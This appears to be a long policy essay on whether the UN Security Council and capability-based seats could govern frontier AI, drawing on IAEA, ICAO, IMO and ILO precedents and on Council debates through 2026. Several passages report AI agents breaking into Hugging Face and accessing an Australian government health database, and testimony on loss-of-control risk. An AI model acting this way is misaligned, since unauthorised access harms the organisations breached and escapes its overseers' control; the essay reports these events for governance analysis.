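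Beijing probably has more power to give its AI companies orders than Washington has, so in that respect China's seat is a better proxy for its companies than the American seat is. It is unclear whether Beijing also knows more than Washington about what its developers' models do in testing, because neither the companies nor the state publishes enough to tell.

### Proposals to bring the companies in

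Leading companies have asked for international oversight. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that Anthropic had said the week before that slowing AI development worldwide would probably be good, if it were possible. Anthropic cited evidence that AI models were starting to help build their successors. Both companies were expected to go public that year, which gave them a commercial reason to prefer a slowdown that binds everyone over slowing down alone, but this does not make the proposal wrong.

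OpenAI wanted much weaker powers for the US regulator, CAISI. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the same month, says that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. It proposes that CAISI eventually test the most capable models before release, but without the power to block their release. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release the model anyway. An international body probably could not slow development if the government of the leading country could not delay a single release.

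Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more detailed plan on 14 July. His Frontier AI Standards Body would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers pay for and a federal agency supervises. Companies would submit models up to thirty days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for deployment in the United States. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template.

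Hassabis's plan would let the industry finance a regulator without giving any company a vote in an international body. The United States would lead the regulator, which suggests that even the head of Britain's most important AI developer does not see the British government as the natural regulator. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in London, Brussels, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body, and would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups.

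Proposals for company seats in an international body are rarer and vaguer. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that technology companies need a role in governing AI because it cannot be governed without them. Existing international bodies include businesses in several ways. The UN General Assembly made the International Chamber of Commerce, a business association, an observer in 2016, so it can attend and speak but not vote. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, lets companies join its technical work, but only states vote on its treaties. Employers and workers vote in the International Labour Organization, but through national delegations. Observer status like the Chamber's would give AI companies a more regular role than occasional invitations to brief the Council, but would not by itself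 oblige them to disclose anything.

### Whether the companies would be regulating themselves

One objection to giving companies a formal role is that they would write and apply their own rules. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the firms whose securities they rated. FINRA addresses the objection by having more public governors than industry ones. But Nguyen and colleagues note a worry that public governors can develop conflicts of interest too, and gradually shift the board away from the public's priorities.

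Supporters of a company role can reply that nobody else has the information, so a regulator that excluded the companies would often be guessing. Nguyen and colleagues agree that expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector, and METR needed OpenAI's data, explanations from its staff and about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

The reply justifies consulting companies, and perhaps making them pay, but not giving them votes. In July, Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did, and METR's investigators worked out the agents' motives within weeks of getting access. The outsiders lacked the right to choose which dates, records and decisions to examine. A legal duty on OpenAI to open its records would have given them that right, but a seat for OpenAI would not.

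Such a duty would also have to cover internal testing. Hassabis's plan starts when a company is preparing to release a model. OpenAI's blueprint would require incident reports only for deployed models, although it also proposes periodic outside reviews of powerful models in internal use. Nguyen and colleagues would go further by writing access to internal models into the funding agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw it. The United States and China are the governments that could turn this into law for most frontier developers.

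## Earlier international bodies that tied membership to technical capability

The membership of international bodies has failed to match technical capability before. In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the UN responded by creating a commission of the Security Council's members plus Canada. Other bodies reserve seats for the states most advanced in atomic energy, or most important in aviation, shipping or industry.

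### The Security Council plus Canada

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission*, created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946. Every state on the Security Council, which then had eleven members, got a seat, and so did Canada whenever it was not on the Council. Britain had submitted the draft on behalf of the five permanent members and Canada, according to United Nations records. Canada mined uranium and had taken part in the wartime bomb project, with a laboratory in Montreal.

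Only one of the Commission's twelve seats therefore went to a state for its technical capability. Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had supplied most of the project's uranium, received no seat. Egypt, Mexico and Poland were members only because they were on the Security Council that year.

The Commission decided by majority vote, and no member had a veto. But it had to send its reports to the Security Council and follow the Council's directions on security, so a permanent member could still veto any plan for controlling atomic energy once it reached the Council.

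### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as the American representative, presented the US plan on 14 June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Most of this came from a report that Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a public power administrator, had overseen that spring. Baruch added punishment for violators and the condition that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

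Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months of its entry into force, and then work out controls. He also refused any change to the veto.

Each side proposed a sequence of steps that would have left the other exposed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs in return for a promise it could not check. Giving up the veto would also have been a much bigger concession for Moscow than for Washington, because most of the Council's members were friendly to the United States and unlikely to punish it.

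Baruch pressed for a vote before the new year, when three elected members would leave the Council and therefore the Commission. On 30 December 1946, the Commission adopted his approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It adopted a second report in September 1947, with the Soviet Union voting against. When the United States asked the Council to approve the Commission's work in June 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution. The General Assembly dissolved the Commission in 1952, by which time the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

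The veto explains only part of the failure. Mayhew's history *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, 2026) describes six years of nearly fruitless debate over how much access inspectors would have and what they could measure. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb in 1946 and might have rejected any plan that stopped that work. Acheson later wrote that Baruch's language on punishment added nothing to the treaty and was almost certain to put the Russians off.

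The Commission's membership explains even less of the deadlock. Every state with a serious atomic programme was a member, and the deadlock was between the two most powerful of them.

### Ten "most advanced" states and a regional list

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, opened in Vienna in 1957. Its founding treaty, the Statute, explicitly ties some seats on its Board of Governors to technical capability. Under Article VI, the outgoing Board gives seats on the next Board to the ten members it considers "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". Producing source materials, mainly uranium and thorium, counts towards this. The Statute also divides the world into eight areas, and if none of the ten is in a given area, the Board adds the most advanced member there. The General Conference, where all members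 sit, elects another 22 Board members for two-year terms, mostly by region.

Each Board member has one vote. A simple majority decides most questions, and the budget needs two thirds. Nobody has a veto.

States disputed this rule from the start. According to Mayhew, an early draft reserved seats for the most important contributors of nuclear material and technical help, and Belgium argued that there would be no agency without the uranium producers. India warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce a "colonial situation" in the atomic age. Egypt wanted states to prove any claim to superiority in atomic energy. Israel said that no other major international organisation used such a tortuous method to choose its governing body.

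The first IAEA Board had five worldwide seats, which went to Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. These were the permanent members of the Security Council, with Canada in place of China. When the government in Beijing joined the agency in 1984, the Board agreed without discussion to raise the number of worldwide seats from nine to ten, and China got a seat that year without displacing another member.

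### Who gets designated

The IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025) lists thirteen designated members for 2025–26: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 2024 document of the same title lists the same countries, except for Belgium in place of the Netherlands. Belgium then returned to the Board through the September 2025 election.

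The list has barely changed in half a century. Of the twelve states that Mayhew records as designated in 1973, all but Italy were on the 2025 list, counting Russia as the successor to the Soviet Union. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 and kept its seat. South Korea has more than two dozen power reactors and exports them, but it has no designated seat. China and Japan already represent its area, so South Korea would have to displace one of the ten. Australia has a designated seat and has never had a nuclear power station, but it mines uranium and has no strong rival in South East Asia and the Pacific.

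The members who decide which states are most advanced are largely the ones who benefit from the decision. An American delegate acknowledged in 1969 that the Board had "11 de facto permanent members", and decades later Iran complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

The Board has departed from the technical criterion at least once. In September 1976, the General Conference asked it to review South Africa's designation to the seat for Africa because of apartheid. South Africa replied, in the IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976), that the Statute allowed the Board to consider only nuclear technology, source materials and location. South Africa read the Statute correctly, and it was more advanced than Egypt by that standard. It mined and enriched uranium, while Egypt had one small research reactor. The Board designated Egypt anyway. Zaire's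 delegate welcomed the change at the next General Conference, according to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1978). South Africa secretly built nuclear weapons in the following years and has since regained the seat.

Russia has kept its seat despite invading Ukraine. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) calls it unacceptable that a designated member continues to violate another member's territory, but acknowledges that the designation rests on Article VI. Replacing Russia would be harder than replacing South Africa was, because nobody could plausibly claim that ten other states are more advanced.

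### Attempts to find a formula

In 1988, an IAEA working group tried dividing the seats on the agency's Board of Governors in six ways: by the number of states in each area, population, nuclear power, research capability, output of source material, and financial contributions. Mayhew quotes its conclusion that the exercise showed "the futility of adopting any single factor". In the 1990s, a group of experts got fairly broad support for a list of criteria but could not agree how to weight them.

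The General Conference agreed in 1999 to enlarge the Board to 43 members, 18 designated and 25 elected. The amendment needs acceptance by two thirds of the membership. In 2025 it had 68 of the 120 acceptances it needed, and the number required rises as more states join. It also requires a list assigning every member to an area, which disputes such as where to place Israel have held up.

States without an area cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, had no area for about three decades and so could not stand, even though the rule names the production of source materials as a qualification. The Far East group admitted it after the 2025 General Conference.

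### Influence without a veto

The major powers have no veto in the IAEA, but Fischer writes in *History of the IAEA* that they exert a decisive influence, especially through daily contact with the Director General and his staff. Washington and Moscow were often at odds before 1963, but they led the agency together for most of the next two decades. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could not block the appointment of Sigvard Eklund as Director General in 1961, and it lost the vote by 46 to 16. Its delegate walked out, but Moscow later came to value Eklund and supported his reappointments.

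The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can find that a state has broken its commitments and report it to the Security Council, but only the Council can impose binding sanctions, and any permanent member can veto them. The Board reported Iran in February 2006, and sanctions followed in December, once all five permanent members had accepted them. An AI agency on the same model could investigate and publish findings without the permanent members' consent, but any of them could veto sanctions against itself.

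### Aviation, shipping and labour

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, has a Council of 36 states, which the Assembly of all members elects. ICAO's 1944 founding convention requires the Assembly to give adequate representation to states "of chief importance in air transport", then to those that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and then to regions not yet represented. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, reserves ten of its Council's 40 seats for the states with the largest interest in providing shipping services, and ten for those with the largest interest in seaborne trade.

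Members of ICAO and the IMO elect the states that fill these council seats, so an important state can still lose. During its war in Ukraine, Russia failed to win re-election to the ICAO Council in 2022 and the IMO Council in 2023, but kept its designated seat at the IAEA.

In 1960, the International Court of Justice considered a dispute over seats on the IMO's safety committee. The IMO's convention then required at least eight of the committee's fourteen members to be "the largest ship-owning nations". The Assembly had passed over Liberia and Panama, which ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage, because foreigners owned most of the ships flying their flags. The court held, by nine votes to five, that ships counted toward the country where they were registered and that the Assembly had set up the committee unlawfully. A rule that gave seats to the states with the most AI compute would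 invite a similar dispute over whether to count compute by its location or its ownership.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, has the oldest of these rules, dating from 1919. Its Governing Body has 56 voting members, of whom 28 represent governments. Ten of the 28 government seats belong to states "of chief industrial importance": Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India protested when it was left off the first list, and the Council of the League of Nations, which then settled such disputes, added it in 1922.

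Employers and workers each hold fourteen seats on the Governing Body of the International Labour Organization (ILO). Their delegates to the ILO's annual conference elect these members, who vote as individuals without instructions from a government. This is the best precedent for giving AI companies a vote, but employers have only a quarter of the votes, workers have the same number, and no firm has its own seat. The founders of a similar body for AI would need to decide who should balance the developers, perhaps the people who use their models or whose jobs are at risk.

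| Body | What earns a reserved seat | Who judges | How often | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Atomic Energy Commission, 1946–52 | A Security Council seat, or being Canada | General Assembly, in the founding resolution | Only as the Council's elected members changed | None inside, but the Council's applied to its plans |
| IAEA Board | Being among the most advanced in atomic energy, worldwide or in an area (13 of 35) | The outgoing Board | Every year | None |
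| ICAO Council | Importance in air transport, or contribution to air navigation (23 of 36) | Assembly of all members | Every three years | None |
| IMO Council | Interest in shipping services or seaborne trade (20 of 40) | Assembly of all members | Every two years | None |
| ILO Governing Body | Chief industrial importance (10 of 56) | The Governing Body, with appeal to the conference | When it sees a need | None, but six of the ten can together block constitutional amendments |

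In 1986 the ILO's members adopted an amendment to abolish its ten reserved seats. The amendment needs ratification by at least five of the ten states that hold those seats, and it was still not in force in 2025.

### An IAEA-style rule for AI

A new AI body could use the IAEA's original five worldwide seats and add one for each of the agency's eight current areas not represented by those five. It could rank countries by the number of notable AI models they produce. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 lists 61 for the United States, 15 for China, 8 for France and 5 for Germany. Canada, Israel and the United Kingdom would tie for the fifth seat with 4 each. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had 3 each, and Egypt had 2.

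The other criterion, the AI equivalent of source materials, is how hard a country would be to replace in the supply of chips. Taiwan would come near the top, but it could not join a body open only to UN members. The United States, the Netherlands and South Korea have obvious claims. Japan makes most of the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers use, and China has most of the rare earths. Germany, which makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, could fairly contest Japan's or China's seat. The regional choices in this column are rough judgements.

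| Seat | By notable models, 2023 | By place in the chip supply chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five worldwide | United States, China, France, Germany, and one of Canada, Israel and the United Kingdom | United States, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, China |
| Latin America | Probably Brazil | Mexico, which assembles servers |
| Eastern Europe | Probably Russia | Russia or Ukraine, for neon gas |
| Africa | Egypt | Perhaps South Africa, for platinum-group metals |
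| Middle East and South Asia | United Arab Emirates | India, for its chip designers |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Singapore | Malaysia, which packages and tests chips |

Only the United States and China win a worldwide seat under both criteria, models and chips. France wins one only under the models criterion, where Britain has to win a three-way tie. Russia gets a seat only as the leading state in Eastern Europe. Under the models criterion, Egypt gets a seat with two models, while Japan and South Korea get none.

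Newer data would not settle the ranking below the top two. Only 13 notable models came from outside the United States and China in 2025, so one or two models could decide a seat. Ranking by compute has a similar problem, because those two countries have most of it and the others have small shares. A capability rule would easily identify the top two, but countries would have to bargain over the other seats.

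### Where atomic energy is a poor guide

The IAEA mostly inspects states other than the most powerful ones on its Board. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, but does not require this of the five it recognises as nuclear-weapon states. When governments began discussing a ban on nuclear tests in 1958, the agency seemed the natural body to verify it, and developing countries would have welcomed a check on the nuclear powers. Fischer writes that Western governments, particularly the United States, insisted that the agency confine itself to peaceful activities. Inspecting frontier AI would reverse this arrangement, because the states with the strongest claim to designated seats, the United States and China, would also be the main ones to inspect.

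Designated seats also brought people with first-hand knowledge of the technology onto the IAEA's early board. They included Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic programme, and the French nuclear chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt. Both worked for their governments. An American governor of an AI agency would probably know much less about OpenAI's unreleased models than OpenAI's staff do.

Atomic capability changes slowly enough for a stable list of leading states to stay roughly right, because reactors take years to build and run for decades. In AI, by contrast, the AI Index credited the European Union with 21 notable models in 2023 and the whole of Europe with three in 2024. A yearly review like the IAEA's could keep up with such changes if the Board were willing to drop members, but the IAEA's Board has seldom done so.

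The IAEA could also offer something in return for inspection. Its founders expected it to supply nuclear material, and it still helps members use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. An AI agency would have less to offer a state that can download a capable Chinese model for free. Access to compute would be a better inducement, but American companies own most compute, and the US government can restrict who uses it.

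## What the Council has done on AI since 2023

Since July 2023, the Security Council has held four formal meetings on AI and a wider debate on technology and conflict. It has adopted no resolution on AI, and no permanent member has vetoed one, apparently because nobody has put a draft to a vote. The evidence on how the permanent members would behave is therefore mostly speeches, plus a few votes on related subjects.

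| Date | Convener | Briefers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | António Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Guterres; Yann LeCun, then of Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford University |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face |
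| 24 November 2026 (technology and conflict) | Held during Latvia's presidency | Guterres, among others |

Convening a meeting takes little support, because the Council's presidency passes to a different member each month, in English alphabetical order, and the president usually picks a subject or two. None of the five meetings appears to have ended with an agreed text.

### From the first meeting to the latest

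At the British meeting in 2023, Guterres backed creating a new UN body for AI. Russia's deputy ambassador questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all, and said experts first needed to debate it in specialised forums, which could take years.

The US-chaired meeting in December 2024 was friendlier than the Council's later meetings on AI. Secretary of State Antony Blinken, who chaired it, praised a General Assembly resolution that China had drafted that year on helping poorer countries build AI skills, according to China Daily (2024). In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked the United States for its leadership in AI governance, including the Assembly's first resolution on AI. Blinken also warned that AI could make cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace, according to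 VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*.

South Korea held an open debate in September 2025, in which states outside the Council could also speak. It asked members how the Council could use its existing powers to address the misuse of AI, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the United Nations' transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Bengio, a guest speaker, said that AI might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that countries that do not trust each other would need technical means of checking any agreement. Choi, another guest, was more worried that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, and asked governments to fund smaller models that others could afford to develop.

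In the same debate, Guterres called for a binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. In November 2026, he was still asking states to start negotiating one, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also called for common baselines for frontier AI systems, shared methods of verifying their risks, and independent oversight. For this work he pointed to the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all member states. Both belong to the General Assembly, so he was not asking the Security Council to write the rules, even when he was addressing it.

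### What the Council has put in writing

A presidential statement is a text that the Council's president issues on behalf of all fifteen members. It carries less weight than a resolution, but every member has to agree to it, so an elected member such as Panama can block one, just as the United States can.

Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists the Council's documents on AI up to August 2025: the records of the first two meetings and one presidential statement. Switzerland drafted the statement, and the Council adopted it on 21 October 2024. In the statement, which covers science, technology and innovation in general, the Council pledged to consider scientific advances more systematically but set no rules for AI.

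Nothing suggests the Council has gone further since. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (September 2026) describes debates, statements and an informal dialogue, but no resolution on AI and no Council body to deal with it. It says that creating such a body, or even a separate agenda item, would take more agreement among the permanent members than currently exists. It doesn't say which of the five would object.

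Technology has also complicated texts on older subjects. On 11 September 2026, members were due to adopt the Council's first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that the talks had been tense, partly because of wording about new technology. Members most readily agree that misuse of technology falls within the Council's remit when it involves terrorism, so this tension is a poor sign for texts about frontier AI.

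On 31 December 2025, the last day of its two-year term, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with fellow Council members France, Denmark and Greece. They recalled the Council's responsibility for peace and security, promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate", and said that states must use AI in line with international law, but took no position on how to govern AI. In the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, Allison Pytlak thinks this vagueness was useful because it let interested members keep following the subject without arguing over whether the Council has jurisdiction.

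That may be right, but only four of the Council's fifteen members supported even this cautious text, and France was the only permanent member among them. A joint statement is also not an act of the Council. It isn't clear whether Slovenia asked the other eleven members and they refused, or it settled for a small group because time was short.

The Council has also discussed AI informally. Members have organised several Arria-formula meetings, which one or more members host outside the Council's official programme. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one in December 2023 on AI and disinformation, and Greece, France and South Korea held another in April 2025. On 2 September 2026, the Council held an informal interactive dialogue, a private format that leaves no official record, about using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts. *Aware but Unwired* recommends starting with uses like these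 because the permanent members are less likely to resist them than limits on their own military AI. However, these uses have little to do with frontier AI risk.

*Aware but Unwired* is more hopeful about the debates themselves, claiming that states gradually build customary international law by repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control". Custom forms when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. A custom could form on human control of weapons, which speakers from quite different governments have endorsed. It is much less likely to form on the development of frontier AI, where the United States has been objecting in the Council since 2025. The practice of the states most affected counts heavily in forming custom, and a state that objects consistently while a rule is forming is generally not bound by it.

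### What the four guests asked for in September 2026

According to the Center on International Cooperation, the French meeting on 23 September 2026 was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. It took place ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government database of health statistics.

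Bengio was the only one of the four guests who does not run an AI company. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design (Xinhua). He also called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He rejected the companies' argument that they would slow down if they could but competition forces them to keep going, and said they are able to slow down.

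Altman told the Council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions about AI by themselves, Reuters reports. He wanted countries to agree on standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities and risks. He also asked for fast, accurate incident reporting, and for secure channels for governments and operators of infrastructure such as power grids to warn each other about new vulnerabilities. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it under control.

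Amodei's proposals went from easy to hard. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would also need ways to evaluate frontier models and verify each other's commitments. Finally, he wanted common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of incidents that matter for global security.

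Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, wanted companies to be required to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. He thought the greatest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He also warned against letting fear and science fiction drive decisions, which seems somewhat at odds with Altman's warning, quoted in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), that "we could lose control of the future to AI".

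All four wanted companies or governments to report more about incidents, but they meant different things by it. Other states learn from a notification that something went wrong, while a full trace would also show them what an agent did before it reached its victim. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 of the agents' actions in the July attack, according to Stanciuc, but when it announced the break-in it could not tell which model was responsible. Delangue asked for the most disclosure, and his company, which earns its money by sharing models, would lose less from openness than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

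The Council is better suited to some of these requests than to others. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons has a precedent in Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously under Chapter VII in 2004. The resolution obliges every state to stop terrorists and other non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council could also oblige states to stop AI developers from helping such actors. The five permanent members would have little reason to oppose that aim, though they might well disagree about how to apply the rule to open-weight models.

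Setting testing standards requires technical specialists, whom the Council does not have. National governments would have to issue any licences, and for most frontier models that means the United States and China. Press accounts of the testimony mention no request for sanctions or any other use of Chapter VII.

### The American refusal

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered the guests for the United States at the same meeting. He said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News. He also said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In a speech to the General Assembly the day before, President Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger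 AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said.

Two of the most important American AI companies asked the Council for international standards, but the American representative spoke against global governance. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes this as a clash between the president and the executives.

This position dates from the change of administration in January 2025. Nine months before the South Korean debate, Blinken had accepted that AI could threaten peace and that the UN had work to do on it. At that debate, Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, which is sympathetic to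 the speech, summarizes it as a refusal to let the UN dictate American AI policy.

The change was sharper in tone than in Council action. The Biden administration chaired a meeting and supported work on AI in the General Assembly, but it did not get a Council resolution on AI and does not seem to have proposed one. The Trump administration has accepted some international cooperation, reaching a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents in the same month that Kratsios spoke. It has most consistently rejected any global body, UN or otherwise, with authority over American developers. It might respond differently to a resolution asking governments to exchange incident reports than to one setting up an inspectorate.

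### China's support for rules made at the UN

In September 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). A year later, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the UN should be the main channel for that work and that developing countries should have more say in it. He also wanted countries to align their rules and technical standards, and to act firmly against terrorists and criminal gangs that misuse AI, according to 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a reprint of Xinhua's account of his speech.

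Fu also warned against countries "banding together" in a technological clique and forcing others to take sides. He named no country, but the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China and has pressed its allies to do the same. Fu said that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology and products. He also encouraged open-source development, which would suit China because its strength is in open-weight models.

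This should not be read as a promise to vote for Council rules, for two reasons. First, "the UN" in Chinese statements does not necessarily mean the Security Council. Fu's emphasis on developing countries fits the General Assembly better, and China has been setting up another forum for AI in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Second, China has not had to choose between its support for global rules and its own industry. To have any effect on misuse, a binding rule on frontier AI would probably have to limit the release of the most capable open weights, and Fu was asking for more openness. China convened none of the five meetings, although it had almost nothing to lose by holding one.

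### Russia, Britain and France

Russia has been the most sceptical of the five about the Council's role. Security Council Report wrote in 2025 that several members were wary of treating AI only as a security matter and preferred the General Assembly or specialised forums. It singled out Russia, which worried that the Council would pre-empt other UN talks on cybersecurity and on autonomous weapons.

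In September 2026, Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks of AI meant first of all keeping humans in control of it. According to 尚 and 谭's Chinese-language Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), the deputy ambassador added that each state should decide on those controls itself, and that any international dialogue should be between governments, include everyone and proceed by consensus.

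Under these conditions, each state would set its own controls, so other countries would have no say in how a developer tests a model that might escape across a border. OpenAI and Anthropic could take no formal part in the dialogue, because it would be only between governments. Requiring consensus among all states would give each of them something like the veto that only five, including Russia, have on the Council.

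Britain and France have been the keenest to involve the Council. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said of the executives' warnings that "we cannot ignore them because they are right", and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Barrot, chairing the meeting for France, said that AI capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control them, and urged states to write common rules within the UN. As far as the public record shows, neither country has submitted a draft resolution to put these proposals into effect.

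### Whether anyone has obstructed the Council

Britain, France and Russia have not blocked any AI rules accepted by the leading AI states, although their power to do so is one worry about the Council's membership. Britain and France have promoted the subject, and the bluntest opposition to international rules has come from the United States, which has the most AI capability to regulate. The worry is more plausible for Russia, which has little frontier AI and has tried to keep the matter away from the Council. But the United States and China have not brought the Council any agreed rules for Russia to block.

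Votes in the General Assembly are better evidence than speeches, although no state has a veto there and a "no" vote has fewer consequences. In December 2024, the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had drafted, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. So the United States, which has the most frontier AI of the permanent members, and Russia, which probably has the least, have each voted against something that the other three accepted.

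Speeches can be a poor guide to votes on the Council. In February 2024, President Putin said that Russia was categorically against putting nuclear weapons in space. That April, the United States and Japan proposed a resolution reaffirming the existing ban on doing so and calling on states not to develop weapons for that purpose. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia said that the draft was a political manoeuvre and that a ban should cover all weapons in space. A permanent member could easily block a draft on frontier AI in the same way, agreeing with its aim in public and then objecting that its wording is too broad, too narrow or too favourable to the United States. China could also reject a text on these grounds, despite having called for global rules for years.

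The absence of vetoes is just as hard to interpret. Diplomats usually sound out the permanent members before they put a draft to the vote, and often drop one that is sure to fail. If that has happened with AI, the threat of a veto has stopped drafts without appearing in the voting records. In that case, the United States would be the member most likely to have posed that threat since January 2025, given what Trump and Kratsios have said.

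But American opposition cannot explain why the only text the Council agreed on between July 2023 and January 2025 was Switzerland's general one on science. During that period, the American government was willing to discuss AI at the UN and even chaired a Council meeting on it. Russia's reluctance may have been the obstacle. There may also have been little to block. Many members thought the General Assembly was the better place for the issue, there had been no incident like the one at Hugging Face, and nobody had worked out what a Council resolution on frontier AI would order states to do.

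That last problem became easier to solve in September 2026, when Amodei gave the Council at least one proposal narrow enough to put in a resolution. Any member can submit a draft. If Britain or France proposed a ban on AI assistance to terrorists seeking biological weapons, modelled on Resolution 1540, the five would have to negotiate over specific text, and any of them that wanted to stop it would have to tell the sponsors or vote against it in public.

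## Whether five vetoes are the wrong arrangement for frontier AI risk

Any permanent member could veto even a narrow resolution, such as a ban on helping terrorists make biological weapons with AI. Critics see this as a reason to address frontier AI risk in another forum. Some of their complaints are specific to the Council, but others would apply to any body that included both the United States and China.

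### Vetoes cast to gain something else

Britain, France and Russia hold three of the vetoes but have little of the compute for frontier AI. A government with little at stake in AI could block a draft resolution on it to punish a rival or win a concession on another subject.

Permanent members have used the veto like this before. In January 1997, China vetoed sending military observers to Guatemala, which recognised Taiwan, and dropped its opposition ten days later. In February 1999, it vetoed extending a UN force in Macedonia, which had recognised Taiwan a few weeks earlier. In June 2002, the United States vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia because it wanted its peacekeepers exempt from the International Criminal Court. The Council granted a one-year exemption twelve days later, and the mission continued.

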